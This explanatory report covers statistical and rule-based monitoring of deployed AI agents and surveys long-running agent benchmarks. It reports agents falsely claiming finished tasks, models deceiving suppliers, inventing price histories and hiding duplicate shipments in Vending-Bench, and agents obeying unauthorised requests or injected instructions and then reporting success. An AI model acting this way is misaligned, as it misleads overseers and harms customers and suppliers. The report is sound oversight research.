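We can estimate $p(x)$, the frequency of each kind of log, from new logs without labels, but old labels let us estimate $\Pr(\text{failure} \mid x)$ only for the past. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove that this limits what we can know about classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. Unless we assume something about the classifier, we can determine its accuracy on new data only if the old labelled data, the new unlabelled data and our assumptions about the change are consistent with just one relationship between inputs and outcomes.

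Even when the logs do change, they can be ambiguous. The retailer's earlier monitor flagged 18 of 500 conversations a day, including 8 of the 10 bad ones. Suppose it now flags 36. The number of bad conversations depends on what stayed the same:

| What stayed the same | Bad conversations a day |
|---|---|
| The chance that a flagged or unflagged conversation is bad | 18 |
| The chance that the monitor flags a bad or good conversation | 33 |
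| The number of bad conversations (the new model writes longer replies, which the verifier scores lower) | 10 |

Statisticians call the first case covariate shift and the second label shift. Garg and colleagues use a similar pair of cases to show that no method works for every kind of change. Any method that estimates the error rate correctly under covariate shift gets it wrong under label shift.

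*Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) gives an example in which the old labels fit two explanations equally well. If all the retailer's past failures were in long conversations about kettles, either the length or the topic could explain them. If customers now start long conversations about books and short ones about kettles, the retailer cannot tell from the new logs which of them will fail. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (July 2026) extends this limit to methods that output a set of possible answers. It reports that, without new labels, these methods cannot guarantee sets that are both reliable for every category and small enough to be useful unless they assume something about how outcomes depend on inputs.

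### Estimating failures from a proxy signal

A retailer willing to make an assumption can do better than guess. Garg and colleagues propose a simple estimator that uses a model's confidence. If 2% of the old labelled cases were errors, they find the confidence level that 2% of those cases fall below. If 5% of new cases fall below that level, they estimate an error rate of 5%. The estimator was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods on a range of image and language datasets. They also say that it must fail for some kinds of change. In world B, its estimate would not change.

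*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to raise alarms from a proxy for errors while limiting false alarms. The researchers train a second model to estimate the first model's errors. Its estimates can be poor, as long as it usually ranks large errors above small ones. Using labelled data, they choose a threshold that selects as many high-error cases as possible while keeping the share of wrong selections below 20%. After deployment, they track how many cases have estimated errors above the threshold.

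The guarantee rests on a short chain of reasoning:

$$\text{bad tasks} \;\ge\; \text{flagged bad tasks} \;=\; \text{flagged tasks} - \text{flagged good tasks}.$$

The retailer can count flagged tasks without labels. It cannot count how many of those flags are false, but it can assume that false flags are no more common than in the calibration data. In the example above, about 10 of the original 18 flags were false. If at most 10 of 36 flags are now false, at least 26 conversations are bad. The method raises an alarm when this lower bound, with allowances for chance, exceeds the old failure rate plus a tolerance.

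If the new model only writes longer replies, false flags rise from 10 to 28, which breaks the assumption and makes the alarm false. Even when the assumption holds, it protects only against false alarms, and the monitor can still miss a fault such as the one in world B.

Amoukou and colleagues tested the method on more than 7,000 artificial changes to four tabular datasets. It detected 83% of the harmful changes, and 11% of its alarms were false. Simply averaging the second model's error estimates detected 67%, with 41% false alarms. The second model explained only 10% to 26% of the variation in errors, so the method worked here even with weak estimates. But the researchers made the changes by removing groups of cases from the main model's training data and then bringing them back. This suits a method that uses only inputs, because the harm came from recognisable kinds of input.

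They also trained income classifiers on 2014 US census data, one for each state, and applied each to the other states and to later years. The method detected 48% of the harmful changes, compared with 1% for the simpler method. It detected them an average of about 430 cases after they began, and 1.9% of its alarms were false.

*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents a later method, D3M, which aims to flag only the changes that make a model worse. Its guarantees also depend on assumptions about the change. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) object that the assumptions behind label-free methods are hard for operators to check, and that these methods usually need many samples.

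### Telling new customers from new failures

In December, more gift recipients contact the agent. If it handles them as well as before, the retailer does not want an alarm. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor that adapts to such changes in the inputs but raises an alarm when outcomes stop matching predictions.

For each case, the monitor measures the gap between a model's prediction, such as how many days a refund will take, and the actual outcome. It then calculates a conformal p-value, which is roughly the share of cases, including the new one, with a gap at least as large as the new one's. If nothing has changed, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A bettor who expects unusually large gaps can start with a balance of 1 and multiply it by $1.5 - p$ after each case. This factor averages 1 if nothing has changed, so the balance is a test martingale,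 like those used for single tasks. A p-value of 0.05 multiplies the balance by 1.45, and thirteen in a row bring it above 100. If nothing has changed, an alarm set at 100 has at most a 1% chance of ever going off. The actual method bets on both small and large p-values.

When the mix of customers changes, the monitor reweights past cases to match. If gift recipients made up 10% of past customers and now make up 30%, each past gift case counts three times and every other case counts 0.78 times. The p-values are then evenly spread again, if the weights are right and outcomes still depend on inputs in the same way.

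A second martingale tracks only the inputs. It signals when to start reweighting and helps diagnose alarms. If only the main martingale raises an alarm, the link between inputs and outcomes has probably changed. If both do, the inputs have probably shifted too far for reweighting to work.

The limit on unlabelled data still applies here, because the main martingale needs the true outcome of every case it processes. Only the second martingale can run without labels, and it would detect nothing in world B.

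Prinster and colleagues changed the relationship between inputs and outcomes in three tabular datasets and compared their monitor with an earlier one that tracks the error rate directly. When the chance of ever raising a false alarm was limited to 1%, their monitor took an average of 116, 190 and 173 cases to detect the change, while the earlier one took 537, 603 and 803. Most of this advantage disappeared when they instead required an average of 20,000 cases before a false alarm. Their monitor then took 102, 156 and 143 cases, while the earlier one took 111, 154 and 193.

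The fifth version of the paper also corrects the theory. The first four versions omitted the condition that a new case may depend on which cases came before it but not on their order. Without this condition, the theorem is false, as a counterexample with three observations shows. The correction does not affect the experiments, because they test a hypothesis under which cases are independent. But an agent that learns from its conversations does not produce independent cases, and Prinster and colleagues leave agents to future work.

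### Outcomes that arrive late

Some labels arrive later without anyone reviewing the work. A customer whose refund got lost may dispute the charge with her bank two weeks later. Suppose the share of conversations that end in a dispute rises from 1% to 3%. If disputes arrived immediately, a cumulative-sum chart would detect the rise after about 820 conversations, or 1.6 days. If they take 14 days to arrive, the alarm comes after nearly 16 days, and about 7,000 more customers use the faulty agent in the meantime.

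Delays also make recent work look better than it is. If half of all disputes arrive within a week, the retailer will have seen at most half of the disputes about last week's refunds. Comparing that number with the full count for an earlier week could hide a doubling of the failure rate. The retailer can avoid this by counting disputes over the same period after each refund, such as the first seven days. This gives a faster answer but uses only half of the disputes.

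*DynGraphAgentBench* (Han, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests how language models choose software to detect fraud and other anomalies in streams of payments and similar records. The models choose in eight consecutive periods, and the labels for each period arrive one period late. When a model chooses for March, say, the latest labels available are from January. In one stream of simulated payments, the share of fraud varied between 7% and 41% from period to period, so labels that old could be badly out of date.

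Past results helped little in this test. Average precision measures how well a ranking puts true cases at the top. Across four datasets, GPT-6 Astra's choices had an average precision of 0.134 with access to past results and 0.129 without. The researchers trained each detector with only one random seed, so the difference may be noise. None of the datasets contain agents' logs, so the test gives no direct evidence about them.

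### Random and targeted audits

An auditor can tell world A from world B by using evidence from outside the log, such as a bank statement or a call to the customer, but not by rereading the word "accepted" in the log.

Suppose staff audit 1% of the 500 daily tasks, chosen at random, and 0.5% of all tasks fail silently. Staff then check 5 tasks a day, and an average of 2.5 of the 500 fail. On average, they find one failure every 40 days, and about 100 tasks fail in that time. There is a 37% chance that they find none in those 40 days. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, they would need 598 audits, which take 120 days. After a year, they would have found about nine failures, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 0.9%.

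A targeted audit finds more failures with the same effort. For example, a monitor that flags 80% of bad conversations and 2% of good ones would flag about 12 conversations a day, 2 of them bad. If staff audit 5 of these 12, they find nearly one failure a day on average.

Targeting depends on a good ranking, and a ranking can be worse than chance. Han and colleagues measured the share of all anomalies found in the 3% of cases a detector ranked most suspicious. Choosing cases at random would catch 3%. In card payment data, the detectors chosen by Claude Opus 5 caught 15% of the fraud, and those chosen by GPT-6 Astra caught 5%. On another financial dataset, both models' detectors caught under 4%. On a dataset of Bitcoin transactions, they caught 0.9% and 2.4%, both worse than chance.

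Targeted audits also give a distorted picture of the whole deployment, because about 17% of the flagged conversations are bad, compared with 0.5% overall. If staff audit only flagged conversations, they will miss any fault that never triggers a flag. To correct for this, the retailer can audit some conversations from both groups and weight the results. If staff check 3 of the 12 flagged conversations and 2 of the 488 others, each flagged failure they find counts as 4 failures and each unflagged one counts as 244. The weighted total is correct on average, but it jumps whenever staff find one of the rare unflagged failures.

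### Correcting a cheap judge with a few trusted labels

A language model can judge every conversation at little cost, but it makes mistakes. Prediction-powered inference uses a small random audit to estimate how much those mistakes change the measured failure rate, then subtracts that amount. Suppose a judge marks 4.0% of a month's 14,400 unaudited conversations as failures, and staff audit the other 600. The judge marks 4.5% of the audited conversations as failures, but staff find that only 2.5% failed. The judge's rate was two percentage points too high, so the corrected estimate for the month is 4.0% − 2.0% = 2.0%. The audit alone would have given 2.5%, but the judge marked a higher share of failures in the audited sample than in the rest, so the sample probably contained more failures than usual.

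Zhang and colleagues use a version in which an operator can choose how much weight $\eta$ to put on the judge. If $y$ is the true result of a task (1 for failure), $\tilde y$ is the judge's, $n$ is the number of audited tasks and $N$ the number of unaudited ones, the estimate is

$$\hat R = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{\text{unaudited}} \tilde y \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{audited}} \left(y - \eta\,\tilde y\right).$$

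With $\eta = 1$ this is the calculation above, and with $\eta = 0$ it leaves out the judge. For any fixed $\eta$ the estimate is correct on average, however bad the judge is, because the judge's contributions to the two sums cancel on average.

The weight does affect precision. If 2% of conversations fail and a judge catches 80% of these but also marks 2% of the good ones as failures, it misjudges about 2.4% of all conversations, which is more than the share that fail. At full weight, using this judge would make the 600 audits only as precise as about 470 without it. At the best weight, about 0.43, they would be as precise as about 900. A judge is therefore useful, but it does not come close to replacing the audits when failures are rare.

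Zhang and colleagues use these estimates to build a monitor. After each round, it calculates a lower bound on the average failure rate since deployment and raises an alarm if this exceeds an upper bound on the original rate plus a tolerance. The limit on false alarms holds at every moment, without any assumption about how the data change or how good the judge is. They report that the monitor was quicker and more accurate than existing methods in tests on images, a language model and a telecommunications task.

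The monitor needs new labels in every round. It also averages over the whole deployment, so a long good record makes it slower to detect a rise in failures. If the failure rate doubles from 2% to 4% after 100 good days, the average takes another 100 days to reach 3%.

The audited tasks also have to be a random sample of the work. *Predictions as Surrogates* (2025), which develops a related method, explains that if labelled and unlabelled cases come from different distributions, an analyst has to reweight them, usually with estimated weights. A retailer that targets its audits should record each conversation's probability of being selected, so that it knows the weights. In world B the judge's marks stay the same, so any detection comes from the audits alone.

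### When nearly every alarm is false

Some failures are so rare that even an excellent detector mostly raises false alarms. Suppose one task in 10,000 is bad, like the refunds to the wrong account, and a monitor catches 90% of bad tasks but wrongly flags 1% of good ones. In 10,000 tasks, it raises on average 0.9 true alarms and about 100 false ones, so about one alarm in 112 is real.

At 500 tasks a day, staff would investigate five alarms a day and find a real problem about once every 22 days. After a month or two, they might well stop reading the alarms carefully. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to 0.009%. Showing that a monitor achieves that rate would require running it on about 33,000 tasks labelled as good without a single false alarm.

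A second check of the flagged tasks helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. With the same error rates and independent errors, adding it would raise the share of alarms that are real from 0.9% to 45%, although the two checks together would catch only 81% of bad tasks. If both checks are language models that misread the same phrases, the second adds little. Random audits are too slow to be an alternative here, because at five a day, staff would find a one-in-10,000 failure about once every five and a half years.

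The retailer can catch refunds to the wrong account without a statistical detector, though, by having a program compare the account that receives each refund with the one that paid for the order. If the payment records are right, this check catches every such refund and raises no false alarms.

### Rules for unfinished work

Runtime verification means checking a system's record against precise rules while the system is still running. It suits deployments because some rules, though not all, can be checked before a task is finished.

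"Never refund more than the price" is a safety property. If the agent refunds 50 dollars for a 40-dollar kettle, it breaks the rule at that moment, and nothing it does later can change that. A rule is a safety property if every record that breaks it has a finite beginning after which no continuation could satisfy the rule.

"Every complaint is eventually settled" is a liveness property, meaning that any finite record can be continued in a way that satisfies the rule. Even if a complaint has been open for 200 days, the agent may still settle it on day 201. No monitor can therefore prove that the agent has broken such a rule.

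A rule is monitorable if, whatever has happened so far, some continuation would allow a definite verdict. The complaint rule is not monitorable, because an open complaint may still be settled and a new one may always arrive. Some liveness properties are monitorable, though. A monitor can confirm the property "the agent eventually settles at least one complaint" as soon as the agent settles one, but can never refute it.

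Adding a deadline turns the complaint rule into a safety property. The rule "The agent settles every complaint within 14 days" is broken as soon as a complaint has been open longer than that. A shorter deadline raises alarms about complaints that only need more time, but with a 14-day deadline, a fault can affect 7,000 conversations before the first violation appears.

How much of the record a rule covers can matter as much as its wording. If a checker looks at one action at a time, the agent can refund the same 40-dollar kettle twice without breaking a rule that caps refunds at the purchase price. To catch this, the checker has to add up all refunds for an order, including those from earlier conversations.

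*From Admission to Invariants* (Fernandez, 2026) lists the kinds of rule checkers used for agents: software that checks permissions, classifiers that block unwanted content, programs that check the format of a request, and policy engines, which apply written rules. Fernandez's Agent Control Protocol checks each request before the agent carries it out, and allows it, refuses it or sends it for review. Unlike a simple permission check, it considers the agent's earlier requests.

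Huo and colleagues note that products such as LangSmith and Langfuse record agents' trajectories, but that developers who inspect these records rarely turn what they look for into reusable automatic checks. They cite a study of open-source agent projects in which only 7% to 8% of tests covered areas such as security, privacy, performance and policy compliance. Automatic rule checks can find failures that outcome labels miss, as Huang and colleagues' shop rules did.

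### Drift that breaks no rule

An agent can obey every rule and still behave very differently from the agent its operator approved. Fernandez simulated this with six tools, classed as safe, borderline or risky. At first, the agent chose safe tools 75% of the time and borderline ones 20%. After step 50, these shares gradually moved towards 15% and 75%. In a second scenario, the agent delegated work through longer and longer chains, and in a third, the tool mix shifted further towards risky tools. The rule checker reported no violations in any of the 900 steps.

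Fernandez also calculated a drift score, which compares the current mix of tools, their average risk and the length of delegation chains with a fixed snapshot of the first 50 steps. The score crossed its threshold about 80 steps after the delegation drift began and a little over 200 steps after the other two began. In runs of 1,000 steps, crossing the threshold took nearly 290 steps for the delegation drift and about 750 for the other two.

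The simulation made violations impossible, because the two forbidden tools were not among the six the agent could use, and its delegation chains reached a length of only 5 when the limit was 10. A later test used LangGraph, a common framework for building agents, but a program with set probabilities, not a language model, chose the tools. The experiments therefore show that such drift is possible, but not how often it happens in real agents. They also include no long run without drift, which would be needed to measure how often the score raises false alarms.

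Fernandez proves that a checker whose rules judge actions one by one, and never refer to the agent's original behaviour, cannot determine whether the agent still behaves as it did on approval. Fernandez also argues that all practical checkers work this way. But a retailer could write a rule based on the original behaviour, such as "refunds make up no more than 10% of the last 1,000 conversations", and a program could check it at any time. The result is better read as a reason to add rules about totals and proportions.

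A drift score also measures difference and not harm, so the retailer still needs labels to find out whether a change matters.

### Agents' reports of their own progress

The easiest proxy signal to collect is the agent's own statement that it has finished. Many agent frameworks use this statement to decide when to stop a task. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, tested the accuracy of such statements on the telephone-support tasks of τ²-Bench. They told each agent to end every message to the customer with one of four tags: still gathering information, ready to act, partly done, or completed. To find the correct tag, they replayed the conversation so far in a fresh copy of the environment and checked the resulting state.

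Of the eleven models that ran the full set of tasks, four left out the tag in at least 90% of messages. Others used it but were often wrong in the middle of a task. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 gave the right tag over 90% of the time before acting and about 88% of the time after finishing, but at most 12% of the time in between. Among the five models that did worst mid-task, 82% to 90% of the wrong tags named a stage the agent had already passed, and the rest indicated completion too early.

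In a separate τ²-Bench run, an agent measured an internet speed of 27.5 megabits per second, but the task required at least 200. The agent declared the task done, and the software stopped. A monitor that counted finished tasks would have recorded a success.

A task's circumstances also affected these claims. In scripted tasks, Wang and colleagues took away a tool the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. The share of false claims of completion rose from 6% to 64%, although the task was just as unfinished as before. They measured only whether reports were accurate, so the results are not evidence that the agents meant to deceive anyone.

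Newer models made different mistakes. GPT-6 Astra gave the right tag in every mid-task message but in only 48% of messages after completion, where it tended to report that work remained. These figures come from a lenient reading of its tags, because it wrapped them in a format that the researchers' strict reader rejected. If the retailer's vendor replaced GPT-5.5 with GPT-6 Astra, the share of finished tasks that the agent reported as finished could fall from about 88% to 48%, even if customers received the same service. The retailer would see a sharp change in its logs and need to audit a sample of conversations to learn that only the reports had changed.

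## Experiments with agents that run for a long time

The retailer's audit shows how a few conversations ended, but researchers who run a simulation know how every task ended. They can also restart the same deployment from the first day to see whether it turns out the same way. They can therefore check two assumptions behind any forecast for a whole year: that the failure rate stays constant as the work goes on, and that tests on fresh tasks predict it.

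### A vending machine for a year

In Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025), an agent runs a simulated vending machine. The Decoder reports that the agent starts with $500, pays a daily fee of $2 and has about 2,000 interactions per run. Each task, such as ordering drinks or restocking the machine, is ordinary.

The shortest run by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model now long out of date, lasted about 18 simulated days. It went wrong when the agent wrongly believed its orders had arrived, so its instructions to restock the machine failed. The agent then looked for a support team that did not exist, announced that the business had closed, and sent an emergency email about the daily fees, which were still being charged. The first mistake was small, and most of the damage came from how the agent responded to it. A test that started every task with a correct stock list would not have put the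 agent in that position.

The current version is harder. As Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes it, some suppliers are adversarial, deliveries arrive late or not at all, and customers demand refunds. The score is the agent's bank balance after a simulated year. Andon Labs, the company that runs the test, estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000. That is an estimate of what is possible and not the result of a person who played the year through. The table compares it with the averages that Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gave in late September:

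| Model | Balance after one year | Share of the human estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 25% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 18% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 15% |

Claude Opus 5.5 earned $1,947 less than the older Opus 5 on Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, whose leaderboard lists Opus 5 at $11,182 ± $2,094. A drop like that would worry a retailer whose vendor had just replaced Opus 5 with Opus 5.5, but it could be due to chance. If the ± range is a standard deviation and Opus 5.5's earnings varied as much, the gap is only about 1.5 standard errors with five or six runs per model. If the range is a standard error, the evidence for a real difference is weaker still.

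An agent can also behave badly while earning a good balance. Andon Labs found that all three new models it tested in September deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had agreed. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of concealing duplicate shipments. The test's instructions are to do whatever it takes to maximise the balance, so the models might behave better under ordinary instructions. Still, an operator who monitored only the bank account would have considered GPT-6 Sol's year a success.

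### Twenty machines and a rule-based competitor

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoVend*, gave agents a larger business to run, with 20 vending machines in places such as factories, campuses and offices, one shared warehouse and a catalogue of 1,372 products. The agent starts with 40,000 yuan and operates for 180 simulated days. Orders take three days to arrive, and each day's visit to a machine costs 35 yuan. The score is the final value of cash and unexpired stock.

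The researchers ran each model three times. They also ran a conventional program that sets stock targets from the previous 30 days of sales:

| Operator | Average final assets (yuan) | Standard deviation | As a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309,000 | 34,000 | 11% |
| Rule-based program | 211,000 | 2,000 | 1% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148,000 | 17,000 | 11% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134,000 | 27,000 | 20% |
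| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103,000 | 11,000 | 11% |
| Kimi K3 | 92,000 | 42,000 | 46% |

All 15 runs by language models made money, but only those by GPT-6.1 Sol beat the program.

The spread between runs came mostly from the agents. Every agent run used the same simulated world and random seed. The program ran with three different seeds, which changed its luck with customers, but its results varied by only about 1%. A retailer that deploys an agent gets only one run, so it cannot average over several. Extending that run by more days provides less information than separate runs would, because every later day depends on the same early decisions.

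Three runs are also too few to estimate an average precisely when runs differ this much. If Kimi K3's results follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for its average is about zero to 195,000 yuan. Kimi K3 fairly clearly did worse than the program, but its rank among the other three weak models could easily change with another three runs.

Shi and colleagues took more care than most to make their simulated customers realistic. They built the demand model from 220,128 sales at 99 real machines and tested it on eight weeks of data they had held back. It reproduced total sales to within 0.7%. For a single machine in a single week, its errors were 47% of sales, compared with 56% for carrying forward the last four weeks. They chose how customers respond to prices and weather without validating those choices, so conclusions about pricing are less reliable than those about stock.

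A simulation of this kind also leaves out much of what the retailer worries about. The simulated buyers don't write in to complain, and the vendor never updates the model running the business. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* has models think up real businesses and try to make a profit. Eight of the businesses on its page had made 11 sales between them, and all eight were losing money. That is too few sales to tell whether simulated profits predict real ones.

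### Mistakes that come back

Some failures in the vending business are visible only when a reviewer compares different days. On day 163, GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send four units of a product to each of several machines, although the warehouse had only three left. The system rejected all four requests, and the agent sent the three units to one machine. A reviewer who saw only that day would probably conclude that the agent had recovered sensibly. Five days later, it made the same four impossible requests and recovered in the same way.

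Kimi K3 bought the same bundle of 21 products six times between days 136 and 169, including some that had not sold at all in that period. The warehouse already held 2,158 units of one of these when the agent ordered 80 more. In a DeepSeek run, a machine earned 5 yuan between two visits on consecutive days, and the agent paid 35 yuan for the second visit to add four units. Each order or visit went through without an error, and each was a small loss that the agent could repeat for months.

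Shi and colleagues picked these cases to illustrate kinds of failure, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often such failures happen. But they suggest that a deployment monitor could count how often an agent repeats a mistake it has already corrected, which a per-task evaluation cannot do. The agents had a notebook that persisted from day to day, so the correction could have carried over. The retailer's monitor could likewise check whether the agent repeats a rejected refund request a week later.

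The choice of proxy signal also matters, because a monitor that tracked only waste or only pricing would have flagged the wrong agents. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wasted the least stock and lost the least profit through its prices, yet it finished second to last. Its machines stood empty on a quarter of all machine-days, compared with 1.7% for DeepSeek, which wasted the most stock. GPT-6.1 Sol earned the most money even though its prices were the furthest from the best available. Its pricing lost it about 30 yuan per machine per day, while no other operator lost more than 5.

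### Whether performance falls over time

These businesses mostly grew more slowly towards the end, despite the agents' added experience. Shi and colleagues compared daily growth in assets on days 16 to 45 with days 136 to 165, and found that it was lower in the later period in 13 of the 15 runs and on average for all five models. Several agents did get better at individual parts of the job. DeepSeek earned more gross profit late in the run, but higher spending on warehouse space and visits used up most of the increase.

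The researchers warn against concluding that the agents got worse with time. The weather, the holidays and the stock in hand differed between the two periods, and these differences could have slowed growth even if an agent worked as well as before. Growth can also fall without any task failing. To isolate the effect of long operation, an experimenter would have to hand the business on day 136 to a fresh copy of the agent, with the same stock and no history, and let both copies run to the end. Without that comparison, the results are reasonable evidence that the agents did not steadily improve, but only weak evidence that they got worse.

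### The same task in worse surroundings

An agent's failure rate can change even if the agent does not. In a deployment, other people write to the agent, records contain unchecked text, and tools break. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, measured the effect of such conditions by giving agents the same task in clean and hazardous surroundings.

They started from 618 tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of nine apps for things like email and payments. Each task has a clean version, up to four versions with one hazard each, and a version with all its hazards together. The instruction and the correct result are the same throughout, so any loss must come from the hazards or from chance. In one task, the user asks the agent to change a password to one the user has picked, and a contact has sent an email saying to use a different one. The average results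 for 16 models were:

| Hazard | Pass rate | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | |
| Somebody other than the user asks for a change to the task | 37.7% | 31.8 |
| Text asks for a change in an app the task does not involve | 53.6% | 15.9 |
| A tool returns an error that leaves open whether the action took effect | 56.6% | 12.9 |
| Text in a record tells the reader to do something unrelated | 62.8% | 6.7 |
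| All four together | 31.3% | 38.2 |

The four separate losses add up to 67.3 points, but the four hazards together lower the average pass rate by only 38.2. The main reason is probably that they often break the same tasks. A task that fails under each of two hazards counts twice in the sum but only once when the hazards are combined. If the hazards broke tasks independently, the average pass rate with all four would be about 21%.

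Overlap cannot fully explain the results, because some models did better with all four hazards than with the worst one alone. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 45.6% of tasks when somebody other than the user asked for a change, and 56.0% when the other three hazards were there too. Claude Opus 5's pass rate rose similarly, from 35.4% to 45.8%. Several odd messages in one inbox may make a model more suspicious than a single one does, though the experiment did not test this.

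Testing hazards one at a time can still miss failures. Of the failures that Lia and Dipta detected in the combined versions, 18.9% appeared in none of the matching single-hazard runs. They call this an upper bound because they cannot always observe the underlying outcome. Some of it must also be due to chance, because an agent may fail in one run and succeed in the next under the same conditions. An operator who tested each hazard separately and added up the results would overestimate the total loss and could also miss some kinds of failure.

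Results on the clean tests did not predict which model would cope best with hazards. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on the clean tests but first with all the hazards, where it passed 72.5% of tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol dropped from second place to seventh as its pass rate fell from 92.5% to 29.5%. It still solved only 44% of the hazardous tasks when a task counted as passed if at least one of four attempts succeeded.

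At the same time, the share of runs in which an agent falsely claimed to have succeeded or to have taken an action rose from 27.4% to 61.4%. The fault hazard could also cost the retailer money directly. If the payment provider returns an error after paying a refund, an agent that tries again without checking may pay the customer twice.

The size of the overall loss depends on how the researchers designed the hazards. Hidden instructions caused failures in 3.6% of previously passed tasks when they arrived in an email and in 24.3% when they arrived in a text message. Real customers also do not bring four hazards to every conversation. If 5% of the retailer's 500 daily conversations contained all four, and the agent's success rate fell by 38 points in those, it would fail in nearly 10 more conversations a day, about double its present number. The retailer would have to learn the real share from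 its own logs.

### Losing sight of what the user asked for

The most damaging hazard in this experiment was a plain request from someone not authorized to make it. The agent complied in 46.2% of runs where it received such a request, compared with 19.5% for instructions hidden in a record. It complied about as often when the requested change involved money or passwords as when the change was easy to undo. Lia and Dipta cite a finding by Geng and colleagues that models can give more weight to constraints framed by social authority than to those from the system's operator or the user.

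In about half of the runs where the agent read the message, it acted on the request and told the user that the task had succeeded. In the retailer's case, a customer might ask for a refund to her own card while her brother writes that it should go to his account. If the agent acted on his message, the refund would go to him and the confirmation would look normal.

Stronger models came across more of these messages, probably because they read more of the records around a task. This was one reason the five models that did best in clean surroundings lost 46.7 points on average, while the five weakest lost 24.5. The weakest models also had fewer points to lose, since they passed fewer tasks to begin with. Even so, a better score on clean tests may not make an agent proportionally safer in use.

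Each task in this experiment starts afresh, so the experiment measures departures from the user's goal within a task, not a gradual loss of the goal over months. Such departures could do more damage in a long deployment if the agent stored the brother's account number in memory and reused it for the next refund.

### Memory with and without access to the truth

Asgari, Kiciman and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents*, studied what an agent can learn from its past tasks when nobody tells it which ones succeeded. They compared three conditions. In the first, the agent never sees a label showing whether a task succeeded. In the second, an expert labels ten tasks before deployment, and the agent gets no labels afterwards. In the third, the agent sees the true result of every task. No operator could provide this, but it might show how much labels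 help.

The paper's own method, SelfSuite, has the agent's underlying model write a small set of judges before deployment, based on the public policy, the tool descriptions and three sample tasks. After each attempt, the judges inspect the resulting records as well as the conversation. If they reject the attempt, the agent gets one more try, and the software keeps the second attempt only if the judges clearly prefer it. The agent also stores lessons, with a count of how often each one came before a success or a failure.

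The main alternative, Agentic Context Engineering (ACE), keeps a written playbook that the model revises as it works. All the results below are for GPT-5.5, with 25 customer-service tasks from τ²-Bench and 25 AppWorld tasks in each of five repeats. The version of ACE with access to every result is the researchers' own reimplementation:

| Access to the truth | Method | Customer service | AppWorld | Overall |
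|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Plain agent without memory | 74.4% | 78.4% | 76.4% |
| None | SelfSuite | 78.4% | 86.4% | 82.4% |
| None | ACE | 71.2% | 91.2% | 81.2% |
| Ten labels | SelfSuite | 79.2% | 89.6% | 84.4% |
| Ten labels | ACE | 77.6% | 90.4% | 84.0% |
| Every task | ACE (reimplementation) | 69.6% | 91.2% | 80.4% |

Most of these differences are small relative to the noise. The overall scores varied by roughly 3 to 7 points between repeats, and the customer-service scores by more. With ten labels, both methods were reliably better than the plain agent. Without labels, SelfSuite was 6 points ahead, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.3 to 12.3. In a separate set of runs it was 7.8 points ahead, with an interval that just excluded zero.

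Most of SelfSuite's benefit appears to come from the second attempt. Removing it lowered the customer service score by 14.9 points. In a simulation, the software can discard the worse of two attempts, but the retailer cannot take back a refund that has already reached the wrong account. To use the method, the retailer would have to let the agent try each task in a copy of its systems before acting in the real ones.

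The judges would also make poor alarms. After calibration with ten labels, the judge for the retail tasks rejected 25% of correct attempts and accepted 53% of wrong ones. On a day with 490 good conversations and 10 bad ones, that would produce about 123 false alarms and 5 true ones. Such a judge can still help decide when to retry, because an unnecessary retry does little harm and the first attempt is usually kept.

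### Where the results on memory disagree

Without any labels in this experiment, ACE's memory playbook raised the AppWorld score from 78% to 91%, while the customer-service score fell from 74% to 71%, a change well within the noise. Asgari and colleagues point out that an AppWorld agent gets direct feedback because it writes code, which either runs or fails. A customer-service agent that breaks a refund policy gets no error message.

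This fits the earlier experiments in which stored experience made agents less safe. Shao and colleagues' service agent learned to associate refunds with high ratings, and the agents in *MemEvoBench* got slightly worse when simulated users rewarded shortcuts. In all these cases the agent judged its past work by something other than whether the work was right. Asgari and colleagues may have seen the same problem when they gave their reimplementation of ACE a playbook based on ten labels. When the agent kept revising the playbook by its own judgement, its customer-service score was 3.2 points lower than when the playbook was frozen. The five differences had a standard deviation of 3.4 points, so the gap could be due to chance.

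Bad feedback does not fully explain the problem, because true labels did not solve it. On customer service, the first version of ACE scored 72.8% when it graded itself and 72.0% when it was given the correct result of every task. The second version scored 75.2% and 69.6%. Asgari and colleagues suggest that frequently rewriting the playbook discards the lessons, whether or not the labels are correct. That may be true of the first version, but the second adds lessons without rewriting everything, and true labels did not help it either.

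The streams were perhaps too short for lessons to matter. The 25 customer-service tasks in each repeat were split among an airline, a shop and a phone company, so only eight or nine came from the shop. The retailer's agent handles about that many conversations in 25 minutes. Removing all of SelfSuite's memory improved the result in two repeats and made it much worse in the other three. Since the effect changed direction between repeats, it could be quite different after 50,000 tasks.

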